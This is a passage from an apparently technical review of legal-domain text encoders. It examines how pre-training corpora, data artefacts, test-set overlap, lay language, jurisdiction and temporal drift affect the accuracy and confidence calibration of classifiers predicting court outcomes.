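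Refinement can still favour a model that misses violations, even though Gu and Hopkins designed it to measure ranking separately from accuracy. Suppose two of ten cases involve a violation and a model answers "no" to all ten. Its logits are −1 and −5 for the two violations, −2 for one of the other cases and −6 for the remaining seven. Only one of the 16 right-wrong pairs is reversed, so refinement is 0.06, which is very good, although F1 is 0.

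Adding 1.5 to every logit keeps the cases in the same order, from most to least likely to involve a violation, but the logit of −1 becomes 0.5, so the model now correctly predicts a violation in that case. F1 rises to 0.67 and AURCC improves, but refinement worsens to 0.22. The shift corrects an error that already had low confidence, while the remaining error has higher confidence than two correct answers with logits close to zero.

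Refinement is also undefined on an article where a model makes no errors, so averaging over articles requires either leaving that article out or filling in a number. Depending on which method the program uses, a model that never predicts "yes" could avoid the penalty or even gain from it.

The study's breakdown by article frequency is the best evidence that rare articles are not the whole explanation. Santosh and colleagues sorted the 14 articles into four groups, and InCaseLawBERT had the best refinement and BERT the worst in every group. The most frequent group contains only one article, which must be Article 6, the right to a fair trial. That article has hundreds of violations in the test cases, so its score cannot depend on a handful of errors. However, these results, like the overall averages, combine plain confidence with the dropout scores, so they do not show whether InCaseLawBERT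 keeps its lead with dropout.

The same breakdown helps explain the results for LexLM-large, which did badly on rare articles and better on frequent ones. The researchers suggest that a large model needs many examples to use its extra parameters.

### How narrow was the narrow corpus?

In their introduction, Santosh and colleagues warn against an "exclusive focus" on a task-specific pre-training corpus, but none of the five encoders was pre-trained on one. Legal-BERT's corpus had the largest share of human rights cases, at only 4.3%.

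Legal-BERT's share of human rights cases was also only about one and a half times LexLM's. These cases account for 0.4% of the tokens in LexLM's legal corpus, against 59% for American court decisions, and by that measure Legal-BERT's share was about ten times as large. But LexLM's developers sampled small collections more often than their size would dictate, to keep the largest from crowding out the rest, so human rights cases supplied 2.9% of the text LexLM trained on.

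LexLM was probably trained on more human rights text than Legal-BERT in absolute terms. Chalkidis and colleagues trained Legal-BERT for about 40 passes through its corpus. LexLM was trained on roughly 256 billion tokens of legal text, of which 2.9%, or about 7.4 billion, were human rights text. Its human rights collection has only 78.5 million tokens, so training covered it roughly 95 times. If repeated exposure to the Court's judgments were what harmed confidence, LexLM-base should have done worse than Legal-BERT, but it did slightly better in the study's averages. The other legal text in LexLM's training may have diluted the effect, but the study did not test this.

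### Differences the study could not control

Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to pre-train their own encoders, so they used existing ones, which differ in much more than the share of human rights text. InCaseLawBERT had 2.3 million training steps, more than twice as many as BERT or Legal-BERT, and extra steps can improve an encoder whatever the text. LexLM started from RoBERTa, which had already trained on far more general text than BERT. The study did not include RoBERTa, which would be the fair general baseline for LexLM. The encoders also use different vocabularies.

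Isolating the effect of the corpus would require further pre-training several copies of one encoder for the same number of steps on the same amount of legal text, varying only the share of human rights cases (none, a few per cent, half or all). The researchers say they could not run the experiment of pre-training on human rights cases alone. They also caution that their results may not hold for other courts, because they come from a single dataset in which simple word patterns can predict many outcomes.

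BERT and Legal-BERT are the most closely matched of the five encoders. They have the same architecture and were each trained for a million steps, and they differ mainly in their pre-training text and vocabulary. With dropout variance, Legal-BERT's refinement was better than BERT's by 0.013 to 0.017 on all three tasks. With plain confidence, the two models were equal on the allegation task, while Legal-BERT was worse by 0.009 on the assisted violation task and better by 0.010 on the violation task.

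## Pre-training on the task's own documents

None of the five encoders compared on abstention had been further pre-trained on human rights cases alone. Further pre-training on the task corpus is the narrowest option, and it takes little extra effort because the developer already has the text. It usually improves accuracy, but researchers have reached different conclusions about its effect on confidence.

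### Accuracy gains from a task corpus

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) compared pre-training on a broad corpus from one field with pre-training on a task's own documents. They started from RoBERTa and continued its gap-filling exercise. For domain pre-training, they used 11 to 48 GB of biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews, and trained for 12,500 steps, about one pass through the text. As a control, they trained RoBERTa for the same number of steps on text from an unrelated field. For task pre-training, they used only the dataset's training documents, without the labels, and went through them 100 times, hiding different words each time. They also tested domain pre-training followed by task pre-training.

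They then fine-tuned each version on eight classification tasks, two from each field. The table gives F1, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Labelled examples | RoBERTa | Unrelated field | Own field | Task corpus | Own field, then task corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 4,169 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Sentence roles in medical abstracts | 18,040 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
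| Purpose of a citation | 1,688 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Relations in computer science papers | 3,219 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Partisan news | 515 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| News topics | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness of reviews | 115,251 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

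Further pre-training on the task's own documents improved on plain RoBERTa in all eight tasks, by 0.5 to 4.4 points, and beat pre-training on the much larger field corpus in five. The field corpus gave better results on three tasks drawn from scientific papers, each with fewer than 5,000 labelled examples. Scientific text also differs more from RoBERTa's general training text than news or reviews do. The partisan news result is uncertain because the test set has only 65 documents and scores varied by about five points between runs.

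Extra pre-training steps on unrelated text lowered the score on five tasks, left one unchanged and raised it on the two computer science tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the text, not the additional training. On the computer science relations task, however, unrelated news text alone raised the score by 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the field corpus.

The amount of matching text also matters. When the researchers cut the medical abstracts task to 500 labelled examples and pre-trained on those alone, F1 rose only from 79.3 to 79.8. Adding the rest of the collection, about 180,000 examples, as unlabelled text raised F1 to 83.4. The collection is only 27 MB, but this score was higher than the 82.5 from pre-training on 47 GB of biomedical papers. A developer without such a collection can search the field corpus for sentences similar to the task's. On the citation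 task, adding 500 similar sentences for each task sentence raised F1 from 67.4 to 75.5, about the same score as pre-training on the whole field corpus gave.

An encoder adapted to one task does less well on another. The researchers pre-trained encoders on the documents of one task, then fine-tuned them on another task from the same field. Compared with encoders adapted to the right task, these scored 0.6 points lower on medical abstracts, 2.2 on chemical–protein relations, 3.3 on citations and 0.2 on computer science relations. On the two computer science tasks, the wrongly adapted encoder still beat unadapted RoBERTa, but on chemical–protein relations it scored 80.4, against 81.9 for RoBERTa. An encoder that a court pre-trains on its own judgments to predict outcomes may therefore not help with a different task, such as sorting correspondence.

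Gururangan and colleagues measured only F1. Their results leave open whether the more accurate models also gave lower confidence to their errors.

### The artefact hypothesis

In their 2024 comparison, Santosh and colleagues suggested how pre-training on a narrow corpus could make a model overconfident. A court's documents contain artefacts, which are accidental patterns that correlate with certain outcomes but have no legal bearing. An encoder pre-trained on these documents learns the patterns early, and they "turn challenging to unlearn during fine-tuning". The finished classifier then relies on them too much and gives wrong answers with high confidence. The researchers had no means of testing this explanation.

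Gap-filling never shows the model a label, so an encoder cannot learn from the facts of cases alone that a certain phrase goes with violations. It can learn the Court's stock phrases in detail, which might make them easier to exploit during fine-tuning. A corpus of whole judgments also contains the verdicts, but BERT-type encoders read at most 512 tokens at a time, so the facts and the verdict of a long judgment rarely appear in the same passage.

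A classifier can rely on an artefact and still have justified confidence. Suppose a phrase appears in 90% of the cases without a violation and in few of the others, in both the training and test years. A classifier that relies on the phrase will be right most of the time, so its high confidence will be justified on the test set. That confidence is no longer justified when the pattern changes or disappears, for example because the court's staff adopt a new template. Testing on cases from the same court will reveal this problem only if the pattern changed between the training and test years.

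### Accidental patterns in human rights cases

The human rights cases contain such patterns. Santosh and colleagues (2022) found that the word "represented" was a giveaway in the 2019 collection, and that paragraph numbering was another. The facts of an admissible case follow a section on procedure, so their paragraph numbers start higher. The first number averaged 6.1 in cases with a violation and 1.8 in the others, most of which the Court had declared inadmissible.

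A classifier trained on text that included these numbers reached a macro-F1 of 81.2 at predicting whether the Court found any violation. It scored 51.2 on the test cases with the numbers deleted. A classifier trained without the numbers reached 82.7, so the task did not require them. Inserting "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation could also flip the predicted label.

LexGLUE contains only admissible cases, so its artefacts are subtler. To find them, the researchers trained small decision trees, which predict an outcome from the presence of a few single words. They then removed the words the trees used and trained new trees, repeatedly. One of the researchers, a specialist in the Court's law, marked the words she considered legally irrelevant. For the violation task, these included "stated", "could", "also", "within" and "due", but also "arrested" and "detained". She rejected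 any word that could not enter legal reasoning on its own, so she also marked "religious" in the assisted violation task. Another lawyer might classify some of these words differently.

The researchers then trained the classifier to ignore these signals. They added small networks that predicted the respondent state, the text's length and the presence of the listed words from the encoder's output. Training adjusted the encoder to make these predictions fail while keeping the outcome prediction as good as possible.

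To see what the classifiers relied on, the researchers estimated how much each paragraph contributed to a prediction and compared the top paragraphs with those an expert had marked as relevant in 50 test cases. On the violation task, randomly chosen paragraphs matched the expert's choice 36.7% of the time. The ordinary classifier's top paragraphs matched 40.1% of the time, and those of the classifier trained to ignore all the signals matched 46.0%, each with a standard error of about three points. The ordinary classifier therefore relied on the relevant paragraphs little more than expected by chance. Training the classifier to ignore the signals hardly changed macro-F1 (58.8 before, 58.1 after).

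Some of the leakage comes from how the Court writes its judgments. Staff finalise the facts only once they know the outcome, so they may select and stress facts that fit it. In cases about states' duties to protect people's rights, for example, Santosh and colleagues note that the Court may highlight the national authorities' failures when it finds a violation, and their efforts to bring domestic law into line with the Convention when it finds none. The Court may also include details that show how a case resembles an earlier one or differs from it. All these facts can be true, but a newly filed complaint has not gone through this selection. Medvedeva and colleagues found that predicting outcomes from texts written before the decision is harder than classifying finished judgments.

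A classifier can take a simpler shortcut by recognising the topic of a complaint. In the LexGLUE training cases, the Court found a violation in 85% of cases invoking Article 6 (the right to a fair trial), 87% of those invoking the protection of property, and 31% of those invoking Article 14 (the prohibition of discrimination). A classifier can therefore answer "violated" to every fair-trial complaint and usually be right without weighing the merits.

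These results confirm that classifiers learn patterns without legal relevance, but they do not show that pre-training is the cause. The 2022 study used Legal-BERT as its only encoder, so its results cannot separate the effects of pre-training from those of fine-tuning. Decision trees, which are not pre-trained, found the same words and were nearly as accurate as the neural classifiers, so labelled examples alone are enough to teach these shortcuts. A fairer test of the hypothesis would delete the paragraph numbers for a BERT classifier as well. If Legal-BERT's score then fell much further than BERT's, pre-training on the Court's text would be a likely cause.

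### Test cases in the pre-training text

Pre-training on a task's own documents can also expose the model to the test cases. *What About the Precedent* (2021) takes its 11,000 benchmark cases from HUDOC, the Court's public database, and sets aside 1,000 of them for testing. The 12,554 human rights documents in Legal-BERT's corpus come from the same database, and are enough to include every benchmark case. The test cases date from 2017–2019, before Legal-BERT's release in 2020, and Chalkidis and colleagues mention no step that removed them from the corpus. Substantial overlap is therefore likely, although the published figures do not allow a count.

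Legal-BERT's pre-training data may include more than the facts of these cases. Its human rights documents total about 0.5 GB and average some 40,000 characters, or 6,000 to 7,000 words at six characters per word. The facts of a case in the 2019 collection average about 2,400 words. The corpus therefore probably contains whole judgments, including the reasoning and the verdict, and training passed through them about 40 times.

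Removing the test judgments from a corpus would still leave traces of them, because judgments cite one another. *What About the Precedent* counted 94,167 citations between cases in the collection, an average of about ten per citing case. A later judgment that cites a test case may also state what the Court held in it.

Overlap between the pre-training and test documents should make a model look better than it is. If Legal-BERT saw the test cases in pre-training, their wording is as familiar to it as that of the training cases, but the wording of a new complaint would not be. Its accuracy and confidence scores could therefore be less reliable in use than on the benchmark. Some of Legal-BERT's advantage over BERT may come from this overlap. But overlap should have helped Legal-BERT, so it cannot easily explain why its plain confidence scores were worse than those of InCaseLawBERT, whose corpus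 has no human rights cases.

### Four courts, with and without their own text

Along with *FairLex*, a benchmark for comparing how well legal classifiers work for different groups of people and cases, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) released four encoders that avoid this problem. Each started from MiniLMv2, a small general encoder trained to imitate a larger one, and continued pre-training for ten passes over the training cases of a single dataset, with the test cases left out.

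The four datasets are the human rights cases, US Supreme Court opinions, Swiss Federal Supreme Court cases and Chinese criminal cases. The model sorts the US opinions into 14 subject areas, predicts whether the Swiss court will approve a request, and sorts the Chinese cases into six classes by length of sentence.

T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury (2025) fine-tuned these encoders and the general ones they came from, with five runs of each, and used plain confidence. Each specialist encoder has the same architecture and vocabulary as its general counterpart, so the comparison is closer than any in the 2024 study. They published scores for 37 groups of cases, defined by features such as the applicant's age, the language of the decision or the region of the court. The table shows the number of groups in which the specialist encoder did better and its average advantage across groups, calculated from the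 published scores. Refinement here is multiplied by 100, so one point equals 0.01 in the 2024 study.

| Dataset | Groups | Better macro-F1 | Better AURCC | Better refinement | Average F1 gain | Average refinement gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| US Supreme Court | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Swiss Supreme Court | 15 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
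| Chinese criminal cases | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| All | 37 | 31 | 36 | 34 | | |

The largest gain in accuracy was on Chinese cases from Liaoning province, where macro-F1 rose from 46.75 to 56.70. On French-language Swiss cases, AURCC fell 38%, from 783.50 to 485.48, and refinement improved from 32.13 to 24.95. In the six groups where the specialist encoder had a lower macro-F1, including Swiss cases from Ticino (64.42 to 62.70), its refinement was still better. Pre-training on the task corpus can therefore improve how a model ranks its answers by confidence without improving its accuracy.

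The 37 comparisons are not fully independent. They come from only four pairs of encoders, and every Swiss case appears in a language group and may appear again under its region and its area of law. The published scores are averages without standard deviations, and some differences are tiny. For example, in human rights cases against European states outside the central and eastern group, refinement was 27.58 with the specialist encoder and 27.63 without it.

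The general baselines also differ. In the Swiss and Chinese cases the general encoder was multilingual, so the specialist encoder's extra pre-training gave it more text in the target languages as well as more legal text. A Chinese encoder pre-trained on ordinary Chinese text might have closed some of the gap. No control encoder was trained for the same number of extra steps on general text, although the results of Gururangan and colleagues suggest that such steps rarely help.

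Refinement was worse with the specialist encoder than with the general one in three groups. For applicants aged 35 or under, it was 25.94 against 23.06, and AURCC was also worse (1.67 against 1.46), although macro-F1 was higher (42.90 against 40.27). Refinement was 20.65 against 17.91 for applicants over 65, and 26.03 against 24.37 for facilities as respondents before the US Supreme Court.

These groups are small. If the test cases have the same mix as the training cases, about 90 of the 1,000 human rights test cases involve applicants aged 35 or under and about 125 involve applicants over 65. Only about 18 of the 931 Supreme Court test opinions concern a facility. A few confident errors could produce any of the three results. Younger applicants may still be at a real disadvantage, since higher F1 with worse ranking is the pattern expected under the artefact hypothesis, but there is too little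 evidence to tell.

T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury also conclude that domain pre-training narrows the gaps between groups, but on human rights cases this holds for macro-F1 and only partly for refinement. The refinement gap between men and women shrank from 5.7 to 2.1 points. It grew from 12.6 to 16.9 between the best and worst age groups, and from 15.7 to 17.3 between the two groups of states.

### AURCC grows with the size of the group

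AURCC, as defined earlier, is an average of error rates, so it cannot exceed 1, or 100%. The study's value for Chinese male defendants is 1,886.90, apparently because its program added up the error rates without dividing by the number of cases. The 2024 study's program seems to have done the same.

The figures support this explanation. The AURCC is 151.24 for women and 12.5 times as high for men, although the two groups have nearly the same macro-F1 (59.60 and 59.13) and refinement (30.01 and 31.36). The training set contains 73,952 male and 6,048 female defendants, a similar ratio of 12.2. The AURCC values also add up to similar totals when the same cases are divided differently, 2,038 for the two genders and 2,125 for the seven regions. If the values were averages, the total for the regions should be more than three times the total for the genders.

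This undermines comparisons between groups of different sizes. T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury interpret the higher AURCC of men in the Chinese data as a sign of poorly calibrated confidence, and the higher AURCC of well-represented groups generally as a sign of overconfidence. Group size alone could explain both differences. The study's measure of inequality in AURCC, the standard deviation across groups, has the same flaw. Refinement avoids this problem because its formula divides by the number of right-wrong pairs.

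Comparisons between encoders on the same group remain valid because both are tested on the same cases. If French-language cases make up 35% of the Swiss test set, as they do of the training set, the fall from 783.50 to 485.48 corresponds to a drop in the average error rate along the curve from about 0.13 to 0.08.

T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury also fine-tuned the specialist encoders with six methods for reducing unfairness, such as putting equal numbers of cases from each group in every batch, or giving more weight to the group with the highest loss. On the Swiss and Chinese data, all six gave worse average AURCC and refinement than ordinary fine-tuning for every way of grouping the cases. On the human rights cases, balanced batches improved average AURCC for all three groupings, for instance from 7.66 to 7.23 for defendant states. The researchers fixed a weight in four of the methods at 0.5 for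 all datasets, so better tuning might have changed the results.

### Comparing the 2024 and 2025 findings

The two studies share their first two authors but make different comparisons. The 2025 study compares an encoder pre-trained on the task corpus with one that has no specialisation, and the specialist encoder usually does better. The 2024 study compares legal encoders whose corpora contain different amounts of human rights text, and the one trained on none did best when plain confidence was used. These results could both hold if a narrow legal corpus is better than none and a broad one without the target court's documents is better still. The 2025 study has no broadly trained legal encoder, so it cannot show whether this order is right.

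The *FairLex* encoder made ten passes through 9,000 of the Court's cases after general pre-training on a very large corpus, while Legal-BERT and LexLM made many more passes through their human rights text. The *FairLex* encoders are also much smaller, with six layers and 384 numbers per text, against 12 layers and 768 numbers in Legal-BERT. A smaller model trained for fewer passes may memorise less of the documents. LexLM-large, the largest of the five encoders, had the worst plain confidence scores on the violation tasks, which fits this idea, though other causes are possible.

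If memorising the corpus were the main danger, the *FairLex* design should reveal it more readily than the 2024 design. Its encoders were pre-trained on the training cases but not the test cases, so any overconfidence from fine-tuning on cases already seen in pre-training should lead to confident errors on the test set. On the human rights cases, however, refinement improved by 0.8 points on average, with gains in five groups and losses in two. This is evidence against the strong hypothesis that even moderate pre-training on a court's own documents harms confidence. But the gain is too small and uneven to show a clear benefit, and the strongest support for pre-training on a task corpus comes from the Swiss and Chinese data.

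Both studies test on finished judgments, so they cannot rule out harm from patterns that hold throughout the Court's judgments but not in incoming complaints. Neither study includes a model pre-trained on broad legal text and then on the task's own documents, the order that gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on all eight tasks of Gururangan and colleagues.

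## Text unlike the pre-training corpus

A corpus of a court's own judgments may match the task too closely, but a legal encoder can also be given text that differs in style, subject or jurisdiction from everything in its pre-training corpus.

Lay language is the most obvious case, because statutes, contracts and judgments contain very little of it. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026) found legal content in 1,367 of 2,122 conversations between users and chatbots. In just over half of those 1,367, the user mainly wanted advice on their own rights and options, asking questions such as "Can my landlord evict me for this?" In only 19 did the user mainly want help with an existing legal document.

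### Lay questions and formal legal prose

Li, Bhambhoria and Zhu (2022), in *Parameter-Efficient Legal Domain Adaptation*, tested RoBERTa and Legal-BERT on three datasets ranging from informal to formal. The first comes from Legal Advice Reddit, where more than two million members describe their own legal problems in everyday English. The model chooses the area of law from 11 options, and the post's tag supplies the correct answer. The second comes from Law Stack Exchange, a more formal forum that forbids questions about specific cases, so its users write in general or hypothetical terms. Here the model chooses among 16 tags. The third is the 2019 collection of human rights cases, for which the model predicts whether the Court found any violation. Only some of these cases had paragraph numbers, so the researchers removed them to eliminate one of the known shortcuts in the collection.

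The training sets contained only 32 to 256 labelled forum questions or 4 to 32 court cases, and each classifier was trained five times with different random seeds. The study reports ECE only for the largest of these training sets.

Much of the study concerns prefix tuning, an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. In each layer of an encoder, a step called attention lets every token draw information from the others, with more weight on those that match it best. Prefix tuning freezes the encoder and adds a few invented tokens, the prefix, to every layer. Training changes only the numbers that represent these tokens and the small output layer. Every real token also draws on the prefix, so a good prefix steers what the frozen encoder produces. Li and colleagues used eight invented tokens. Each has two vectors of 768 numbers in each of the 12 layers of base-sized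 RoBERTa, one for matching and one for the information it passes on. This makes 8 × 2 × 768 × 12 = 147,456 numbers, and the output layer brings the total to at most about 160,000, or 0.13% of the model's parameters. A developer can also pre-train the prefix on unlabelled text, with the usual gap-filling exercise, before using any labelled examples.

The table gives macro-F1 and ECE for the largest training sets. "Matching text" means unlabelled text from the same forum or court.

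| Classifier | Reddit F1 | Reddit ECE | Stack Exchange F1 | Stack Exchange ECE | Human rights F1 | Human rights ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72.7 | 0.158 | 67.4 | 0.243 | 66.3 | 0.320 |
| Legal-BERT, fine-tuned | 70.2 | 0.454 | 67.5 | 0.165 | 67.6 | 0.245 |
| RoBERTa, further pre-trained on matching text, fine-tuned | 75.8 | 0.152 | 66.6 | 0.214 | 56.7 | 0.320 |
| RoBERTa, prefix only | 71.2 | 0.412 | 65.3 | 0.263 | 67.1 | 0.253 |
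| RoBERTa, prefix pre-trained on general web text | 72.2 | 0.104 | 66.6 | 0.240 | 66.3 | 0.266 |
| RoBERTa, prefix pre-trained on matching text | 72.0 | 0.133 | 63.1 | 0.242 | 69.4 | 0.214 |

On Law Stack Exchange, fine-tuned Legal-BERT and RoBERTa were equally accurate, but Legal-BERT's ECE was a third lower. Legal-BERT also had the lower ECE on the human rights cases, some of which may be in its pre-training corpus. On Reddit, Legal-BERT's ECE was almost three times RoBERTa's, but its F1 was only 2.5 points lower. A developer who compared the two only on F1 would have had little reason to avoid Legal-BERT.

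With fewer labelled posts, the problem also appeared in F1, where Legal-BERT scored 14 points below RoBERTa with 128 examples and 21 points below with 64. Li and colleagues attribute its weakness on Reddit to its pre-training corpus, which is very formal and contains hardly any slang or colloquial wording.

Overconfidence is unlikely to be the main cause of Legal-BERT's high ECE on Reddit. If the model was right on about 70% of the posts, as its F1 suggests, overconfidence explains at most 0.30 of its ECE of 0.454, and the remaining 0.15 or more must be underconfidence, as with the French prescriptions. A legal advice service using this classifier would send lawyers many correctly sorted posts to check, which wastes their time but is less dangerous than confident mistakes. A temperature below 1 might correct much of the underconfidence, but Li and colleagues did not try temperature scaling.

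Slow learning could produce this pattern. An untrained output layer gives each of the 11 classes a probability of about 0.09, and confidence grows during fine-tuning. Prefix tuning without pre-training the prefix, which the researchers found slow to converge, had a similarly high ECE of 0.412 on the same posts, even though the encoder was RoBERTa. Unfamiliar wording may slow Legal-BERT's learning too. This explanation is a guess, since the study does not report average confidence.

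Differences between the two encoders other than corpus style could also have contributed to the gap on Reddit. RoBERTa had 13 times as much pre-training text, uses a different vocabulary and has about 15% more parameters.

Comparing RoBERTa with a further-trained copy of itself avoids most of these differences. Further pre-training on unlabelled Reddit posts raised F1 by 3.1 points and left ECE almost unchanged, at 0.152 against 0.158. On Law Stack Exchange, ECE improved from 0.243 to 0.214 and F1 fell slightly. On the human rights cases, ECE stayed at 0.320 and F1 fell by almost ten points. With only 32 labelled cases, these results are unstable. A model that is certain of every answer and right two-thirds of the time has an ECE of about 0.33, so both versions were probably almost certain of nearly every answer.

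Pre-training the prefix on general web text gave the lowest ECE on Reddit, 0.104, compared with 0.133 for pre-training it on Reddit posts. A match between the pre-training text and the task therefore cannot explain the improvement over the plain prefix.

### Subject, source and shared vocabulary

Legal Advice Reddit and Law Stack Exchange cover the same subject, but Legal-BERT was well calibrated relative to RoBERTa on only one of them. Evidence from outside law also suggests that similarity to the pre-training corpus in source can matter more than similarity in subject.

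In *M2D2*, Reid, Zhong and colleagues (2022) collected 8.5 billion tokens from Wikipedia and academic papers and sorted them into 145 narrow fields, such as public health or machine learning, within 22 broad ones. They then continued pre-training GPT-2, a general model that predicts the next word, on one field at a time and measured its perplexity (lower is better).

Without further training, GPT-2 had an average perplexity of 26.5 on the Wikipedia fields. The table shows how further training changed its perplexity in the field it trained on and in the others.

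| Further pre-training of GPT-2 on Wikipedia | Same field | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Broad field | 20.7 | 23.3 |
| Narrow field | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| Broad field, then narrow field | 18.8 | 25.7 |

Further training on the narrow text helped more within the field than training on the broad corpus, even though there was less of the narrow text. On other Wikipedia text, the narrow training was hardly better than no further training, while the broad corpus still gave about half the gain it had given within the field.

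Further training on papers from one academic field could make a model much worse at predicting papers from another. GPT-2's perplexity on art papers was 35.1 before any further training, 66.1 after training on mathematics papers and 30.4 after training on philosophy papers.

Reid and colleagues also matched five subjects across the two sources, such as mathematics articles on Wikipedia and mathematics papers. A model trained on the Wikipedia articles had a perplexity of 19.6 on the mathematics papers, while models trained on papers from other subjects averaged 15.1 on them. Training on the same source gave better results than training on the same subject in eight of ten such comparisons. The exceptions were art and philosophy papers, on which models trained on other papers, mostly scientific ones, did badly.

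Vocabulary explains part of this. Reid and colleagues listed the 1,000 most common words of each type (nouns, verbs, adjectives and names) in each field. The more of these words a field shared with the rest of the collection, the better a model trained on that field predicted the other fields. A developer can count shared words in minutes without training a model, and could use the count to compare candidate corpora with a sample of the text a classifier will receive. However, the comparison of legal encoders on Indian text showed that low perplexity does not guarantee accurate classification, and Reid and colleagues did not measure calibration.

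### Different legal systems

Legal encoders can be tested by jurisdiction on LeXFiles, the corpus used to pre-train the LexLM encoders. It contains about 19 billion tokens in 5.8 million English documents, divided into 11 collections from six legal systems. LexLM's developers compared their two encoders with five others: RoBERTa base, RoBERTa large, Legal-BERT, CaseLawBERT and PoL-BERT, a large encoder pre-trained from scratch on 256 GB of mostly American legal and administrative text.

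They first measured how often each encoder filled in a hidden word correctly. The table gives the percentages for six of the collections.

| Collection | RoBERTa-base | Legal-BERT | CaseLawBERT | LexLM-base | LexLM-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU legislation | 72.0 | 83.1 | 61.4 | 78.7 | 81.8 |
| Human rights cases | 72.0 | 83.3 | 61.9 | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| US contracts | 67.5 | 89.1 | 69.5 | 85.1 | 87.8 |
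| US court decisions | 68.2 | 71.6 | 64.4 | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| Canadian court decisions | 62.8 | 73.8 | 64.1 | 76.7 | 80.3 |
| Indian court decisions | 65.6 | 65.2 | 56.3 | 73.3 | 76.2 |

Legal-BERT was far better than RoBERTa-base on European text and US contracts, which its corpus covers. The corpus has no Canadian or Indian text. Legal-BERT was still 11 points better than RoBERTa-base on Canadian decisions, but it was no better on Indian ones. A legal corpus can therefore help with some jurisdictions it doesn't cover and not others.

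LexLM's developers blame over-specialisation for the poor results of CaseLawBERT and PoL-BERT, the two encoders trained on American text. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CaseLawBERT was also worse than RoBERTa-base on US court decisions, the only kind of text it was built for. RoBERTa processed about two trillion tokens in pre-training, compared with 43 billion for CaseLawBERT. The encoders also split text into tokens differently, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

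LegalLAMA, the second test, hides only words that take legal knowledge to predict, such as the name of a crime. The score is the mean reciprocal rank. An answer gets 1 if the model ranks the right term first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The table shows the average multiplied by 100.

| Hidden term | RoBERTa-base | Legal-BERT | CaseLawBERT | LexLM-base | LexLM-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
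| Article of the human rights convention | 39.8 | 91.1 | 37.5 | 91.4 | 94.3 |
| European human rights term | 45.4 | 77.3 | 49.7 | 81.3 | 86.8 |
| US legal term | 47.1 | 60.5 | 66.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |
| Section of Canada's criminal code | 15.8 | 21.9 | 18.4 | 50.6 | 68.8 |

These scores closely reflect the text each encoder was pre-trained on. CaseLawBERT is among the best on US terms but no better than a general encoder on the Convention's articles. Only the LexLM encoders, which had Canadian text in pre-training, do well on Canada's criminal code.

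The third test was classification, where the pattern was weaker. LexLM's developers fine-tuned each encoder on six legal tasks for one pass through the examples, to see how quickly it learned. The three large encoders, LexLM-large, the general RoBERTa-large and PoL-BERT, did best overall. Legal pre-training still helped somewhat at equal size. LexLM-large beat RoBERTa-large on all six tasks, by 0.4 to 2.9 points of micro-F1, and LexLM-base beat RoBERTa-base on five. But Legal-BERT scored 59.1 at predicting which Convention articles an applicant had invoked, against 61.2 for RoBERTa-base, despite its large lead at filling in the article numbers.

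Training for a single pass may make model size look more important than it is. In labelling EU laws, the base-sized encoders scored between 27 and 35 and the large ones above 60, so the smaller models had probably not finished learning. LexLM's developers note that the differences between general and legal encoders shrink after about five passes.

Pre-training on one country's law can also weaken a general encoder's knowledge of law elsewhere. Stammbach found this loss on European human rights terms after further training on US court opinions, and it also appears on LegalLAMA's terms from the EU's Court of Justice. The large ModernBERT's first guess was right for 38% of the EU terms before the American training and 33% after it. A version trained from scratch on American opinions alone got 23% right, so the general model kept most of its knowledge of EU law after further training. The smaller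 ModernBERT lost only two points. Stammbach expects models trained this way to do worse on tasks such as predicting the outcomes of European cases, but did not test this.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) similarly concludes that summarisation models built for one legal system often fail in another, and that they can also have difficulty with different courts in one country. However, training on foreign law does not always make a model's confidence less reliable. When answers on human rights cases were ranked by plain confidence, InCaseLawBERT, which was trained on American and Indian law, had a better ranking than the other encoders.

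### Later decisions

Changes in the law after training can also make text unfamiliar to a classifier. In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) fine-tuned Legal-BERT on either the older or the newer half of the training documents and tested it on later ones. On human rights cases, macro-F1 for predicting violated articles rose from 47.7 with the older half to 52.3 with the newer, and for alleged articles from 43.8 to 49.1. The newer half also gave better results on all the datasets of UK and EU legislation.

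Vocabulary shifted in the same direction. The researchers compared word frequencies in the training and test texts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The divergence from the test cases was 0.236 for the older human rights training cases and 0.155 for the newer ones. Legal-BERT was the only encoder in these experiments, so they cannot show whether legal pre-training makes a classifier's performance hold up better or worse over time.

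*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) compares general and legal encoders over time. It uses 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from 2008–2013, 2014–2021 and the years since the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022. Each model predicts whether the court granted, partly granted or dismissed a claim. The general encoder is the multilingual XLM-R. The legal encoder, Legal-XLM-R, was pre-trained on a 689 GB multilingual legal corpus that Ovcharov describes as mostly English.

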